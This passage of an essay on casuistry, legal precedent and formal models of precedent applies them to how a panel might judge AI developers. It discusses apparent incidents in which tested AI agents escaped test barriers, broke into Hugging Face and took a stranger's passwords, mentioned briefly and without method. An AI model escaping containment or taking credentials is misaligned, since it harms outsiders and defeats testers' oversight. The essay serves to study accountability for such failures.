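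Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. A judge who reaches opposite verdicts on two similar cases proposes a difference to explain them, then looks for another pair of cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature makes no difference there, the judge drops it and revises one of the original verdicts. The procedure is good at eliminating bad distinctions, but it doesn't determine which verdict to give up. The mother could have been just as consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius. The procedure also doesn't help someone with two real duties, like the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. He needed a reason to put one duty first, and he had no inconsistent verdicts to correct.

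Casuistry also depends on shared values. People who disagree about what a hospital or a company is for will choose different paradigm cases, and the method has no moral content of its own to settle the disagreement. Its defenders largely concede this, though they can add that the four principles, which rest on a common morality, have the same weakness. When people cannot agree even on paradigm cases, a casuist can do little more than identify what they disagree about.

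The objection from hidden principles is the most fundamental, because if it holds, casuistry may not be a separate method at all. Arras argued that a casuist needs some norm about which features are relevant in order to compare a case with one paradigm and not another. Anyone who claims to do without such a norm is claiming "immaculate perception". The American philosopher Tom Tomlinson similarly argued that casuistry shares some weaknesses of the principle-based methods it was meant to replace. Moderate casuists and their rivals both accept the point. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), argued that the two approaches are compatible and support each other.

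The casuist can accept Arras's point without giving up much, because a judge can test the norms of relevance against clear cases, as in reflective equilibrium. But the casuist must state the norm plainly so that a critic can attack it.

### The two incidents between a clear wrong and a clear right

Casuists first sort the questions a case raises by type. The July incidents raise questions of at least two types, about how carefully an organisation ran a test and about what it told other people when the test went wrong. The paradigm cases here are of the second type. In the clearly wrong case, a company knows that its system failed safety tests and hides the failures from the public. In the clearly right case, a tester stops a model before it affects any outsider and promptly publishes everything that happened. The maxim is that people who run dangerous tests must not conceal their failures.

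An incomplete description can skew the comparison with clear cases. OpenAI's conduct looks close to the clear case of right conduct if a judge considers only its quick announcement of the link to the break-in, but close to the clear case of wrong conduct if the judge considers only its silence until August about the late-May sighting. The judge needs both facts, along with the circumstances of AISI's disclosure.

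| | Towards the clear right | Towards the clear wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Told Hugging Face and halted the test on finding the link; later published the whole chronology itself | Left the late-May sighting and the advice of 27 June out of its July statements; had a commercial and legal interest in silence |
| AISI | Ended every run within about an hour of the alarm; told GitHub first and the public a week later; admitted its own slow rethinking of internet access | Reported no real-world harm, although a maintainer had to deal with invented people |

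Neither incident was contained, unlike the clear case of right conduct, and the judge has to decide whether that matters. Consistency reasoning helps by comparing similar cases, such as two laboratories that each wait five weeks to report an escape. In one, the model reached only the laboratory's own machines, and in the other it took a stranger's passwords. Most people would think the second delay worse, because the stranger needs to change the passwords. Harm to outsiders therefore makes a delay more serious, but it does not count against a tester who reports promptly. AISI may deserve criticism for allowing open internet access, but that is a separate question about how it ran the test.

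The same reasoning is less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears, because the company told Hugging Face about the link at once, and Hugging Face could replace its credentials without knowing what had happened in late May. Other organisations testing similar models had more use for the early warnings.

The weeks before the break-in are harder to classify. Staff had seen a test barrier fail, which is one element of the clear case of wrongdoing. But concealment requires a decision to keep quiet, and the people who saw the warnings may not have understood them. Neither paradigm covers a laboratory that says nothing about an early warning that, as far as it knows, has harmed nobody. The judge would need a third paradigm, perhaps from aviation, where crews routinely report near misses, and would have to defend comparing flying with testing AI models.

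A casuist could say with fair confidence that AISI's disclosure was close to the clear case of right conduct, though its wording about harm counts slightly against it. The verdict on OpenAI would be split, because its disclosure of the break-in was also close to that case but its July silence about the warnings fell short of it. On the known facts, the silence was still far from concealment. Confidence in the judgment about the silence should be only moderate, because it depends on who left the warnings out of the July statements and why. A record showing that someone did so to protect the company would move the silence most of the way to the clear case of wrong conduct.

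## How an earlier ruling binds a later judge

A casuist who judges that OpenAI's July silence was far from concealment can only try to persuade the next casuist, who may compare the cases again and disagree. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, a judge must follow a higher court's ruling in similar cases, even if the judge thinks it mistaken.

### Binding because of who decided

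In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond explains how an earlier ruling binds a later judge by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A ruling has theoretical authority if the circumstances of the case, such as able judges and thorough argument, give good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps make the law, so that the law is what it is partly because the court said so. A common-law precedent has practical authority, while the casuist's paradigm cases have theoretical authority at most.

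Other legal systems officially give earlier rulings less force. A French judgment on a civil wrong must cite one of five short articles of the Civil Code and does not mention earlier cases, although lawyers regularly cite them in argument. The common law could also have bound judges only to correct rulings. Precedent would still have been useful, because some disputes have more than one acceptable answer and later judges would have to adopt the one already chosen. Common-law courts instead made mistaken rulings binding too, and gave some courts a limited power to undo them.

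### Ratio, remarks in passing and the court above

A judgment normally sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and who wins. Most cases are disputes only about who did what, and they set no precedent. Where the law is in dispute, the court's ruling on it, called the ratio, binds later judges, but its other remarks do not.

Suppose a trustee holds a house for a child's benefit and wrongly gives it to a friend who knows nothing of the trust. The child sues, and the court rules that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. That rule is the ratio. If the court adds that a friend who had paid half the price would also have had to return the house, that remark is in passing, because nobody in the case paid anything.

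A later judge whose case fits the earlier ruling has up to three options. The judge can follow the ruling and order the property returned. The judge can distinguish it if the new case differs in a way that matters, for instance if the recipient has already used the house as security for a loan and returning it would leave them worse off than before the gift. A ruling that distinguishes must keep every condition of the old one, add at least one more, and still give the old result on the old facts. Or the judge can overrule the earlier decision, declaring it wrong and ending its force. Courts normally treat an overruled decision as if it had never been the law, which can surprise people who planned around it.

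A judge's options depend on the court. The English Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court, which was the House of Lords until 2009 and is now the Supreme Court. An appeal court generally follows its own earlier decisions, and usually needs a stronger reason than disagreement to overrule one, such as that the decision was plainly wrong. But any court, even the lowest, may distinguish an earlier case.

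### A snail in a bottle of ginger beer

Judges rarely identify the ratio of their own decision, and even when they do, their exact words do not bind anyone. Later judges have to work out how general the ratio is. Law students usually meet this problem in the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932).

In August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue some ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. The ginger beer came in a dark, opaque bottle. According to Donoghue, she had already drunk some when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated into the tumbler. Her friend had paid, so Donoghue had no contract with the café and instead sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. The Scottish court threw the case out, as it had recently rejected two claims over mice in ginger beer. On appeal, the House of Lords assumed her story was true and ruled by three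 to two that a manufacturer in Stevenson's position owed her a duty to take care.

The bottle was a drink, something people consume, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure if somebody makes it carelessly. Each description gives a different ratio, and Lord Atkin's leading judgment supports more than one. He began by asking about an "article of drink" and ended with a proposition about "products" that reach the consumer as they left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to inspect them on the way. In between, in the passage for which people remember the case, he wrote that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning the people so closely and directly affected by an act that one ought to have them in mind. The summary at the head of the official report uses another description, products "intended for human consumption", which would leave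 out the soap and cleaning powder that Atkin had given as examples.

Lord Buckmaster, in dissent, saw no way to limit the new duty to food and drink. He argued that it would have to cover every manufactured article, and even houses, and asked, "If one step, why not fifty?" Lord Tomlin agreed that there was no logical stopping point. Lord Atkin did not offer one. He warned judges against stating the law more widely than a case requires, and said that in this field "the actual decision alone should carry authority".

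Later cases therefore settle how far the ruling goes. In 1935 the Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from the British Empire, applied it to woollen underwear that had given an Australian doctor a skin disease. In 1977 the House of Lords extended the law of negligence to a council accused of failing to check a building's foundations properly, but it overruled that decision in 1990. Buckmaster had been right that houses would cause trouble, but that was no reason to leave Donoghue without a claim.

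### Three accounts of what a precedent is

The practice of distinguishing is evidence against the simplest account of precedent, on which a court lays down a rule, much as a legislature does, and later judges apply it to every case it covers. If the ratio in the trust case were a rule, it would cover the recipient with the loan, and she would have to return the house. A judge who lets her keep it has narrowed the rule, and even a judge of a low court may do this to a ruling of the highest court, which that judge has no power to overrule. It is hard to see why anyone would design a system of rules that way, since rules are meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences.

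Defenders of the rule account have suggested limiting distinguishing, either by allowing the later judge to make only the exceptions the earlier court would have made or by requiring the judge to presume against making any. Lamond replies that judges observe neither limit. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin accept that their strict version of the rule account cannot explain distinguishing. Stevens (2018) reports in *Reasoning by Precedent* that they would rather abolish the practice, because they think the rival accounts do not constrain judges at all.

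A second group of theorists holds that the principles behind a decision bind later judges. This explains why judgments contain long explanations and why judges are indifferent to exact wording. It also explains some distinguishing, since a judge need not follow a ruling whose reasons do not apply to the new facts. But judges also distinguish cases where the old reasons do apply. The reasons for returning a gift of trust property also apply to the recipient with the loan, but she keeps the house because her loss outweighs them. The account also makes precedents bind too widely. If the principles behind *Donoghue* were binding, a judge would have to apply them far beyond the facts that the ratio covers. In practice, when the facts fall outside the ratio, a judge may treat the case as an analogy and may reject it.

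On Lamond's own account, a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons. The court in the trust case considered everything on both sides, including the friend's good faith, and concluded that the child's claim was stronger. Later judges must treat that conclusion as correct, whatever they think of it. They cannot distinguish the case by pointing out that the new recipient also acted in good faith, because the first court already found good faith insufficient. They can rely on a new fact, such as the loan, if it makes the case against returning the property stronger than it was on the original facts.

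The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon have since built a formal model on this idea. Its weak point is that a judge who believes the first recipient should have won must still ask whether the second has a better claim than the first, and Alexander doubts that people can generally make such judgments. Stevens, who thinks comparing the two cases directly helps a judge see the best argument for following the earlier ruling, gives an example of what happens when nobody compares them. A cruel parent rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes another for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because only one of them has a missing tooth. Any two cases differ somehow, so a judge who need only name a difference is not bound by any earlier ruling.

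Despite this weakness, Lamond's account fits the practice best, and it implies that a ruling on an AI developer should record the facts that favored the losing side as well as those that decided the case. Suppose a panel condemned a company for running an unmonitored test, and its ruling omitted the fact that the company had isolated its machines. The next company to isolate its machines could then present this as a new fact and escape a precedent that ought to bind it.

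### From mislabelled poison to motor cars

The American legal scholar Edward Levi argued in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) that judges change legal categories by applying them. His main example was the law on dangerous products, starting with *Winterbottom v Wright*, an English case of 1842 in which a mail coach broke down and left its driver permanently disabled. The contractor responsible for the coach had promised the Postmaster General, but not the driver, to keep it in good repair, and the court held that the driver could not sue. American courts adopted the same rule, and New York's highest court then spent decades deciding which products were dangerous enough to be exceptions.

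| Year | Product | Did the maker or seller owe a duty to people it had no contract with? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | A jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as dandelion extract | Yes |
| 1870 | A flawed balance wheel on a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | A steam boiler that exploded | No |
| 1882 | A painters' scaffold ninety feet high | Yes |
| 1908 | A bottle of aerated water that burst | Yes |
| 1909 | A restaurant's coffee urn that exploded | Yes |
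| 1916 | A motor car with a wheel of defective wood | Yes |

In Chief Judge Ruggles's account of the first case, *Thomas v Winchester*, a doctor prescribed dandelion for Mary Ann Thomas, but she took belladonna from a mislabelled jar. The jar had passed through two other druggists before her husband bought it. A jury awarded $800 against the owner of the firm that first sold it, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*. On appeal Ruggles distinguished the old rule, reasoning that the duty came from the danger to human life and did not depend on any contract. He added that the builder of a defective wagon would still owe nothing to a stranger who hired it.

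Lawyers could now argue about which things were "imminently dangerous." The court held that the saw's wheel was not, since its maker had pointed out the flaw to the buyer and the wheel had run for five years before it broke. It put the scaffold in the category because a fault in it would naturally throw the painters to the ground. By 1908 the court required less certainty of injury. A servant had lost an eye when a bottle exploded, and an expert who tested seventy-five bottles of the same kind found that five of them exploded.

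Donald MacPherson was driving his new Buick at eight miles an hour when a wheel collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without testing it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) wrote for the majority that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care. He pointed out that nobody builds a scaffold or a coffee urn to hurt people, so the exception could no longer be confined to things like poison and guns. It had to include anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly, at least where the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. On that reading, the exception covered most of the cases that the *Winterbottom* rule had once excluded. A standard American textbook, quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished"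 the rule in negligence cases.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who had written the 1908 ruling on the bottle, dissented. He argued that the court in 1882 had thought the scaffold dangerous in itself, whereas a car at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous than a horse-drawn carriage at the same speed. He also argued that any change to the law should come from the legislature. According to *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, the two judges used the same method differently, since Cardozo relied on the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases and Bartlett on what the judges had written in them.

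Cardozo had the stronger argument about what bound the court. Neither Ruggles's remark about the wagon, which was made in passing, nor *Winterbottom*, an English case, was binding. The two New York rulings against him concerned the saw and the boiler, and he distinguished both, the second because the buyer had tested the boiler himself. But Bartlett was right that the result went further than any earlier case, and that manufacturers had good reason to believe the law was otherwise. The year before, a federal court had ruled for Cadillac in a case about the same kind of defect.

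The story shows how precedent can cover inventions that no one foresaw. The judges of 1852 knew nothing of motor cars, but their principle could still apply because, as Cardozo put it, the principle stays the same while the things subject to it change. Extending it to cars took sixty-four years, and England took until Donoghue v Stevenson in 1932. Courts could act only when somebody had been hurt, had sued and had appealed, and the people hurt by the saw and the boiler went without a remedy. Buick learned of its duty after it had sold the car, and an AI developer that is the first to receive a ruling on some practice will likewise learn of its duty after it has acted. OpenAI's staff went from a first warning to a break-in within about six weeks, so a body that judges AI developers could not wait for lawsuits.

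### Whether a panel on AI should follow its own mistakes

If a country sets up a panel to judge AI developers' conduct, with no appeal court above it, the panel's members will eventually regret an early ruling. Whether they should still follow it depends on which of the usual reasons for following precedent apply to them.

Equality requires the same verdict in like cases when the earlier court chose between acceptable answers. When somebody innocently buys stolen goods, for example, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Once a court has chosen, the next buyer can fairly ask for the same treatment. An AI panel would face many questions like this, such as whether a laboratory has five days or ten to warn others about a fault in its test barriers. It should keep to whichever it picks, because developers compete and the one held to the stricter limit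 would be at a disadvantage. But equality does not require anyone to repeat a mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the panel wrongly excused one company for running an unmonitored test, that company was lucky, and the next has no right to be excused too.

Another reason to follow an earlier ruling is that people may have relied on it. This is circular as a reason for having precedent at all, because people are entitled to expect a body to repeat itself only if it has a practice of doing so. A supplier who fills one order may hope for another but has no right to it. A new panel could therefore announce at the start whether its rulings will bind it. If it says they will, developers may design their test procedures around them, and the panel should take that into account. It should give at least as much weight to people outside the companies who bear the risk of a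 lenient ruling.

Predictability is the strongest reason to follow earlier rulings, and it can justify following some that are wrong. If developers can work out from published decisions how the panel is likely to rule, they can plan their tests to comply, which they could not do if the panel began afresh each time. But this benefit must be weighed against the harm a bad ruling does while it stands. The predictions must also rest on the published decisions. Large companies might learn to forecast a panel of five by getting to know its members, but as Stevens notes, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that would mean the judges' personalities, rather than the law, were deciding cases. Small firms and the public would also have no way to make such forecasts.

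Judges also save work by not reopening settled questions. Cardozo argued in lectures published in 1921 that their labour would grow almost to breaking point if every past decision could be challenged in every case. This saving matters much less to a panel that hears a few cases a year. Most of its work would be finding out what happened, as it was for the outside investigators at OpenAI, and a precedent does not shorten that.

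The case for strictly binding a panel to its earlier rulings is weaker when no court sits above it. In an ordinary legal system, a higher court can correct a bad ruling, both for the company that lost and for everyone else it would affect. If a panel at the top also refuses to overrule itself, its mistakes stand unless a legislature corrects them. The House of Lords held in 1898 that its own decisions bound it, and only Parliament could correct a bad one until 1966, when the judges announced that they would depart from a decision when it seemed right to do so. A legislature may be slow to attend to a panel on AI testing. The panel would do better to commit itself to following or distinguishing its rulings, while keeping a power to overrule them that it uses openly and with reasons. Without that power, its members would be tempted to escape bad rulings by distinguishing them on trivial differences.

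In AI testing, judges may need to distinguish earlier rulings more often than overrule them. If a panel had approved open internet access like AISI's in 2024, when models were weaker, it could condemn the same practice in 2026 without calling its earlier ruling wrong, because the models' greater ability would be a new fact that counted against the tester. The panel could help testers notice the change earlier by stating in the original ruling what it assumed the models could do.

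## A worked example: what one ruling on an AI failure would settle

Lamond holds that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons. If so, anyone who knows which reasons a court weighed and which side won should be able to work out which later cases the ruling settles. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) shows how to do this with lists of facts and a little set theory. It describes cases in the style of HYPO, a 1980s computer program that generated arguments about trade secret cases. The method is simple enough for a panel judging AI developers to apply by hand.

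### Factors, a rule and an outcome

A factor is a fact that counts for one side. The example here uses five invented factors, which no court or panel has adopted.

| Factor | Fact | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | The hazard had appeared in the developer's earlier tests | Against the developer |
| p2 | The failure harmed a third party | Against the developer |
| d1 | The developer disclosed the failure promptly | For the developer |
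| d2 | The run was a safety test | For the developer |
| d3 | The practice was common in the industry | For the developer |

A ruling consists of the factors present in the case, an outcome, and a rule that gives the reason for the outcome. The reason can include only factors that favour the winning side, but it need not include all of them. Suppose a panel hears a case with the factors {p1, p2, d1, d2} and finds the developer at fault under the rule "p1, so at fault". These facts resemble the Hugging Face incident, although a panel judging OpenAI would first have to decide whether its disclosure was prompt.

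The panel found p1 sufficient although d1 and d2 were both present, so it has ranked p1 above d1, above d2 and above the two together. Any larger reason that includes p1, such as p1 with p2, must also outrank them. In general, a ruling ranks a set of factors B above an opposing set A whenever B includes the panel's whole stated reason and the losing side had every factor in A. The rule "p1, so at fault" does not make every developer that had seen its hazard before at fault, because factors that the panel has not yet weighed may outrank p1.

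Under the reason model of precedent, a later panel may decide its case either way, as long as its ruling does not rank two sets of factors in the opposite order from an earlier ruling.

### A broad ruling

The next case concerns a company whose chatbot developed a fault that its testers had seen before release. The company told the public promptly, and nobody outside it was harmed. Because the chatbot was an ordinary product, the company cannot argue that it was running a safety test. The factors are {p1, d1}.

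The panel could excuse the company only by citing d1. That would rank d1 above p1, which contradicts the first ruling. The panel therefore has to find against the company, even if its members think that prompt disclosure should have been enough. This might surprise the members of the first panel, since the developer in their case had harmed somebody. But they left p2 out of their reason, and so committed themselves to the view that p1 outweighs d1 even without p2.

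Now suppose another chatbot company's case has the same facts, except that most of its competitors had released their products after similar tests. The factors are {p1, d1, d3}. The panel may excuse this company, because nobody has yet ranked d3 against p1. The panel's reason must include d3, since excusing the company on d1 alone would contradict the first ruling. The panel may also find against the company if it thinks common practice is a poor excuse.

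The lawyers' test for distinguishing gives the same answers. Excusing the company that followed common practice narrows the old rule to "p1, unless d3", which still condemns the original developer. Excusing the other chatbot company would require narrowing it to "p1, unless d1", which would have excused the original developer too. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that narrowing rules and ranking reasons are equivalent accounts of precedent. He argued that courts are best seen as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, a view he develops at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025).

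Each ruling adds to the ranking. If the panel excuses the company under the rule "d3, so not at fault", it places d3 above p1. From then on it must excuse any developer that followed common practice and harmed nobody, even one that disclosed nothing. If it writes "d1 and d3, so not at fault", only developers that also disclosed promptly are entitled to the same result.

### A narrow ruling on the same facts

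If the panel had reached the same verdict in the original case, {p1, p2, d1, d2}, under the rule "p1 and p2, so at fault", it would have ranked p1 and p2 together above d1 and d2. It would not have decided whether p1 alone was enough.

The panel is free to rule either way when the chatbot company with the factors {p1, d1} comes before it. If it excuses the company, it ranks d1 above p1. That is consistent with the narrow ruling, which ranked d1 below p1 and p2 combined, just as one person can be stronger than either of two others but weaker than the pair.

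A simpler account of precedent, which Larry Alexander named the "result model", disregards the panel's stated reason. Under it, a later case must go the same way only if it is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favored the winner and no new factor that favors the loser. The chatbot company's case lacks p2, so it is weaker against the developer than the original case, and the panel may excuse the company even if the first panel wrote that p1 alone was enough.

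| Later case | Broad ruling ("p1") | Narrow ruling ("p1 and p2") | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p1, d1} | At fault | Open | Open |
| {p1, d2} | At fault | Open | Open |
| {p1, p2, d1} | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| {p1, d1, d3} | Open | Open | Open |
| {p2, d1} | Open | Open | Open |

The five factors allow 21 combinations with at least one factor on each side. The broad ruling settles six of these and the narrow ruling settles three, counting the original facts in both cases. The result model settles the same three as the narrow ruling, because the narrow ruling includes every factor that favored the winning side in the original case.

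How far a ruling binds therefore depends on how broadly the panel states its reason. A reason that names fewer factors decides more later cases. Lord Atkin's wider description of the ginger beer likewise covers more cases than his narrower one. Toulmin remembered the National Commission's members agreeing on verdicts but not on the reasons for them. When panel members disagree in this way, their successors may be able to apply only the result model to the ruling.

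Before it publishes, a panel can check how far its wording reaches by listing the cases that the broad ruling would settle. The list will include {p1, d1}, so the panel can consider whether it really wants to condemn a company that harmed nobody and owned up at once. But it should also look at {p1, d2}, which is roughly where OpenAI stood on 7 July, after the late-May sighting and before the break-in. Under the broad ruling, OpenAI's staff would have known that they were already at fault, whereas the narrow ruling would have given them no guidance until their agents had harmed somebody. For a panel that wants to prevent harm, this is a strong reason to prefer the broad ruling. If condemning the company in {p1, d1} seems too harsh, the panel can add a factor for whether the developer carried on after the warning.

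### Choosing the factors

Someone has to choose the factors first, and much of the judging happens in that choice. Here, p1 refers to the developer's own earlier tests. AISI's most recent warning came from OpenAI's public statement about a different test, so on that evidence neither version of the ruling would bind a panel judging AISI. If p1 had been "people in the field already knew of the hazard", the broad ruling might well have covered AISI. The model doesn't help to choose between the two wordings.

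Each factor must also favour the same side in every case, which is hard to arrange. A safety test counts for the developer because it has a public purpose. But it also counts against the developer, because anyone testing for a dangerous ability has notice that the model may have it. A panel could split d2 into one factor for purpose and one for notice, but this would lengthen the list and create more combinations that no ruling has settled.

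Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, defends accounts like Horty's against the objection that a panel free to add factors could escape any precedent by naming a new difference. A difference helps a judge only if it is a reason for the side the judge wants to favour, which the missing tooth in Stevens's example was not. Rigoni concedes that a judge may pretend to find a fact important, but adds that a judge bound by strict rules can also cheat, by pretending that a word in the rule means something else. In the reason model, a panel that uses such a pretence to excuse a favoured company under the rule "d3, so not at fault" must then excuse that company's rivals on the same ground.

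### Factors have no size

A factor is either present or absent, so a failure that wastes an outsider's afternoon and one that shuts down a hospital both count as p2. Suppose a panel excuses the developer in the first case because it disclosed promptly. The panel has then ranked d1 above p2, so it must also excuse the developer whose system shut down the hospital if that developer disclosed promptly, unless some further factor counts against that developer.

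In *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019), Horty replaced factors with dimensions, which are scales on which a case can favour one side more or less strongly. A reason is then a threshold on a scale, such as "at least ten people lost private data". Unfortunately, once cases have dimensions, the reason model binds in exactly the same cases as the result model, however broadly a panel states its reason.

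Suppose a failure exposes the data of 1,000 people, and the panel rules "at least ten people, so at fault". The next failure exposes 500 people and is otherwise the same. The earlier reason applies to it, but a panel can still excuse the developer by ruling "no more than 500 people, so not at fault". That reason did not apply in the earlier case, so the earlier panel never ranked it below any other reason, and the two rulings are consistent. A panel can do the same whenever the new case is weaker, on any scale, for the side that won the earlier one. It has to follow the precedent only when the new case is at least as strong for that side on every scale.

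Horty suggested two repairs. Under the first, if an earlier rule for the other side applies to the new case, a panel cannot rely on any dimension that rule used. The earlier rule here concerned the number of people, so the panel would need another difference between the cases. The second repair lets panels use only acceptable reasons, such as thresholds at certain salient values. If the permitted thresholds are 10, 100 and 1,000, the panel cannot draw a line at 500 and must find against the developer. In a case with 80 people, it would still be free to decide either way. Horty proposed a further change in *Modifying the reason model*.

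Fixed thresholds seem the better solution for a panel on AI, which could publish them in advance. Under the ban on reusing a dimension, once one panel had set the threshold for data loss at ten people, no later panel could excuse a developer because only twelve people had lost data. Somebody would still have to choose the fixed thresholds, much as somebody had to choose the factors.

If the tested model's ability were a dimension, a panel could also distinguish a lenient ruling about an older model, and so decline to apply it to a newer one, as long as the permitted thresholds are fine enough to separate the two models.

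### When rulings conflict

Horty's reason model assumes that existing rulings do not contradict one another. In practice they often do, and even a single panel may contradict itself as its members change. Read literally, the model requires each new ruling to leave the whole collection consistent. No ruling can do that if the collection is already inconsistent, so the panel could not decide any case.

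Ignoring the panels' reasons does not avoid the difficulty. In a trade secrets example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), the plaintiff won one case and lost another in which its side was stronger. A court that applies the result model to a third case, between those two in strength, then has to decide it for both sides.

Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), took up Horty's suggestion that a court need only avoid adding new contradictions to those it inherited. In one example, people who have moved abroad want to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job and the same short stay, but she had opened a local bank account as well. She won because of the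 job. The two rulings conflict over whether a job outweighs a short stay. The court could have avoided the conflict by relying on Mrs B's bank account, which nobody had weighed.

Mr C also has a short stay and a permanent job, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because the ruling on Mr A shows that a job does not outweigh a short stay. The ruling on Mrs B does not support his case, because she had kept no house. A verdict for Mr C would place a job above a short stay and a house together, which no court has done. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Two panels may disagree about whether prompt disclosure makes up for having seen the hazard earlier, but a developer that also harmed a third party still loses.

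A losing party may want to know which fact made the difference. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) explains a verdict as a dispute in which each side replies by adding facts. On the short stay alone, the home country wins. Mr C replies by adding his job, which lets him cite the ruling for Mrs B. The home country then adds the house, which decides the case because Mr C has no reply left.

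Canavotto proves that a court following this test always has at least one verdict open to it and never has a duty to decide for both sides. Canavotto also gives a shortcut that makes the test easy to apply. The court may not give a proposed ruling if an earlier ruling conflicts with it and no earlier ruling supports it. An earlier ruling supports the proposed one if it went the same way, for a reason included in the new ruling's reason, even though the losing side then had at least the factors that the same side has now. With ten factors on each side, checking every pair of opposing reasons would take about a million comparisons. With thirty past rulings, fifteen for each side, the shortcut takes at most 45.

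Sometimes either verdict would contradict some earlier rulings and agree with others. Canavotto suggests that the court should then prefer the verdict with fewer rulings against it and at least as many in its favour. This is a reasonable tie-breaker for courts of equal standing that all gave their cases the same care. But a panel on AI might have a dozen brief rulings on minor failures and one long ruling on a serious failure, and the brief rulings would prevail if the panel simply counted them.

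*When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds each ruling's court and date to the model, so that a higher court's ruling or a later one can take priority. A single panel with no court above it has only the dates to go by, and these are a poor guide if its members contradicted an old ruling without noticing. The panel would do better to announce which of the two rulings it now rejects. Until then, it can use Canavotto's test to keep deciding cases without making the conflict worse.

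## The written codes that AI developers are held to

A new panel would have no earlier rulings to follow, so in its first cases it would rely mostly on written codes. AI developers already face several kinds, which differ in how much they leave to judgment. International bodies have agreed on principles that settle almost no cases on their own. Large developers have written safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards. Lawmakers have begun to make those frameworks binding and to add deadlines and fines.

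### Principles from the OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for AI in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They concern shared prosperity, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted ten principles, starting with proportionality and doing no harm. Companies and professional bodies wrote many other codes. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, cite a count of 84 sets of guidelines, which largely agreed on transparency, fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

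The list looks much like medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that the likeness was misleading, because medicine had advantages that AI development lacked:

- doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, and a doctor has a duty to put the patient first, whereas a developer also has to satisfy investors;
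- doctors inherit professional norms about what good practice is;
- hospitals have tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees;
- a doctor who breaks the norms can lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

Medicine needed a long time to gain these advantages, so a young industry's lack of them does not prove that principles will always fail there. Of these gaps, the one in accountability has narrowed most since 2019. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. In 2019 hardly anyone could hold a developer to account in these ways for ignoring its published principles. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No.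 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, the state's attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its own published safety framework. But engineers at AI companies do not need a licence, so no one can discipline them by revoking it.

The gap in practical methods has narrowed too, though mainly on paper. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes how a chain of institutions could specify a principle for a particular product. For example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standards body defines fairness for some use, and other bodies settle how to test for it, supply the tools and certify the systems that pass. Parts of this chain already exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. But Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions had no legal mandate, no agreed categories and no set procedure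 for reporting incidents. Three American states have since passed mandates and a common definition, but too recently to prove that the method works.

The other two gaps have changed less. California's lawmakers called published safety frameworks an "industry best practice", which suggests that some professional norms are forming. A developer still stands to gain from releasing a model before its rivals do, and the people the model might harm do not share that aim.

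### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

In a safety framework, a company usually defines a level of dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to adding certain safeguards when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published an early and influential example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

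The codes that AI companies write for themselves are much easier to apply than the OECD's principles, because they contain rules. A company cannot complain that it had no notice of a rule it wrote. But the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can amend the text. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, though these are one analyst's ratings.

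### Laws that make the frameworks binding

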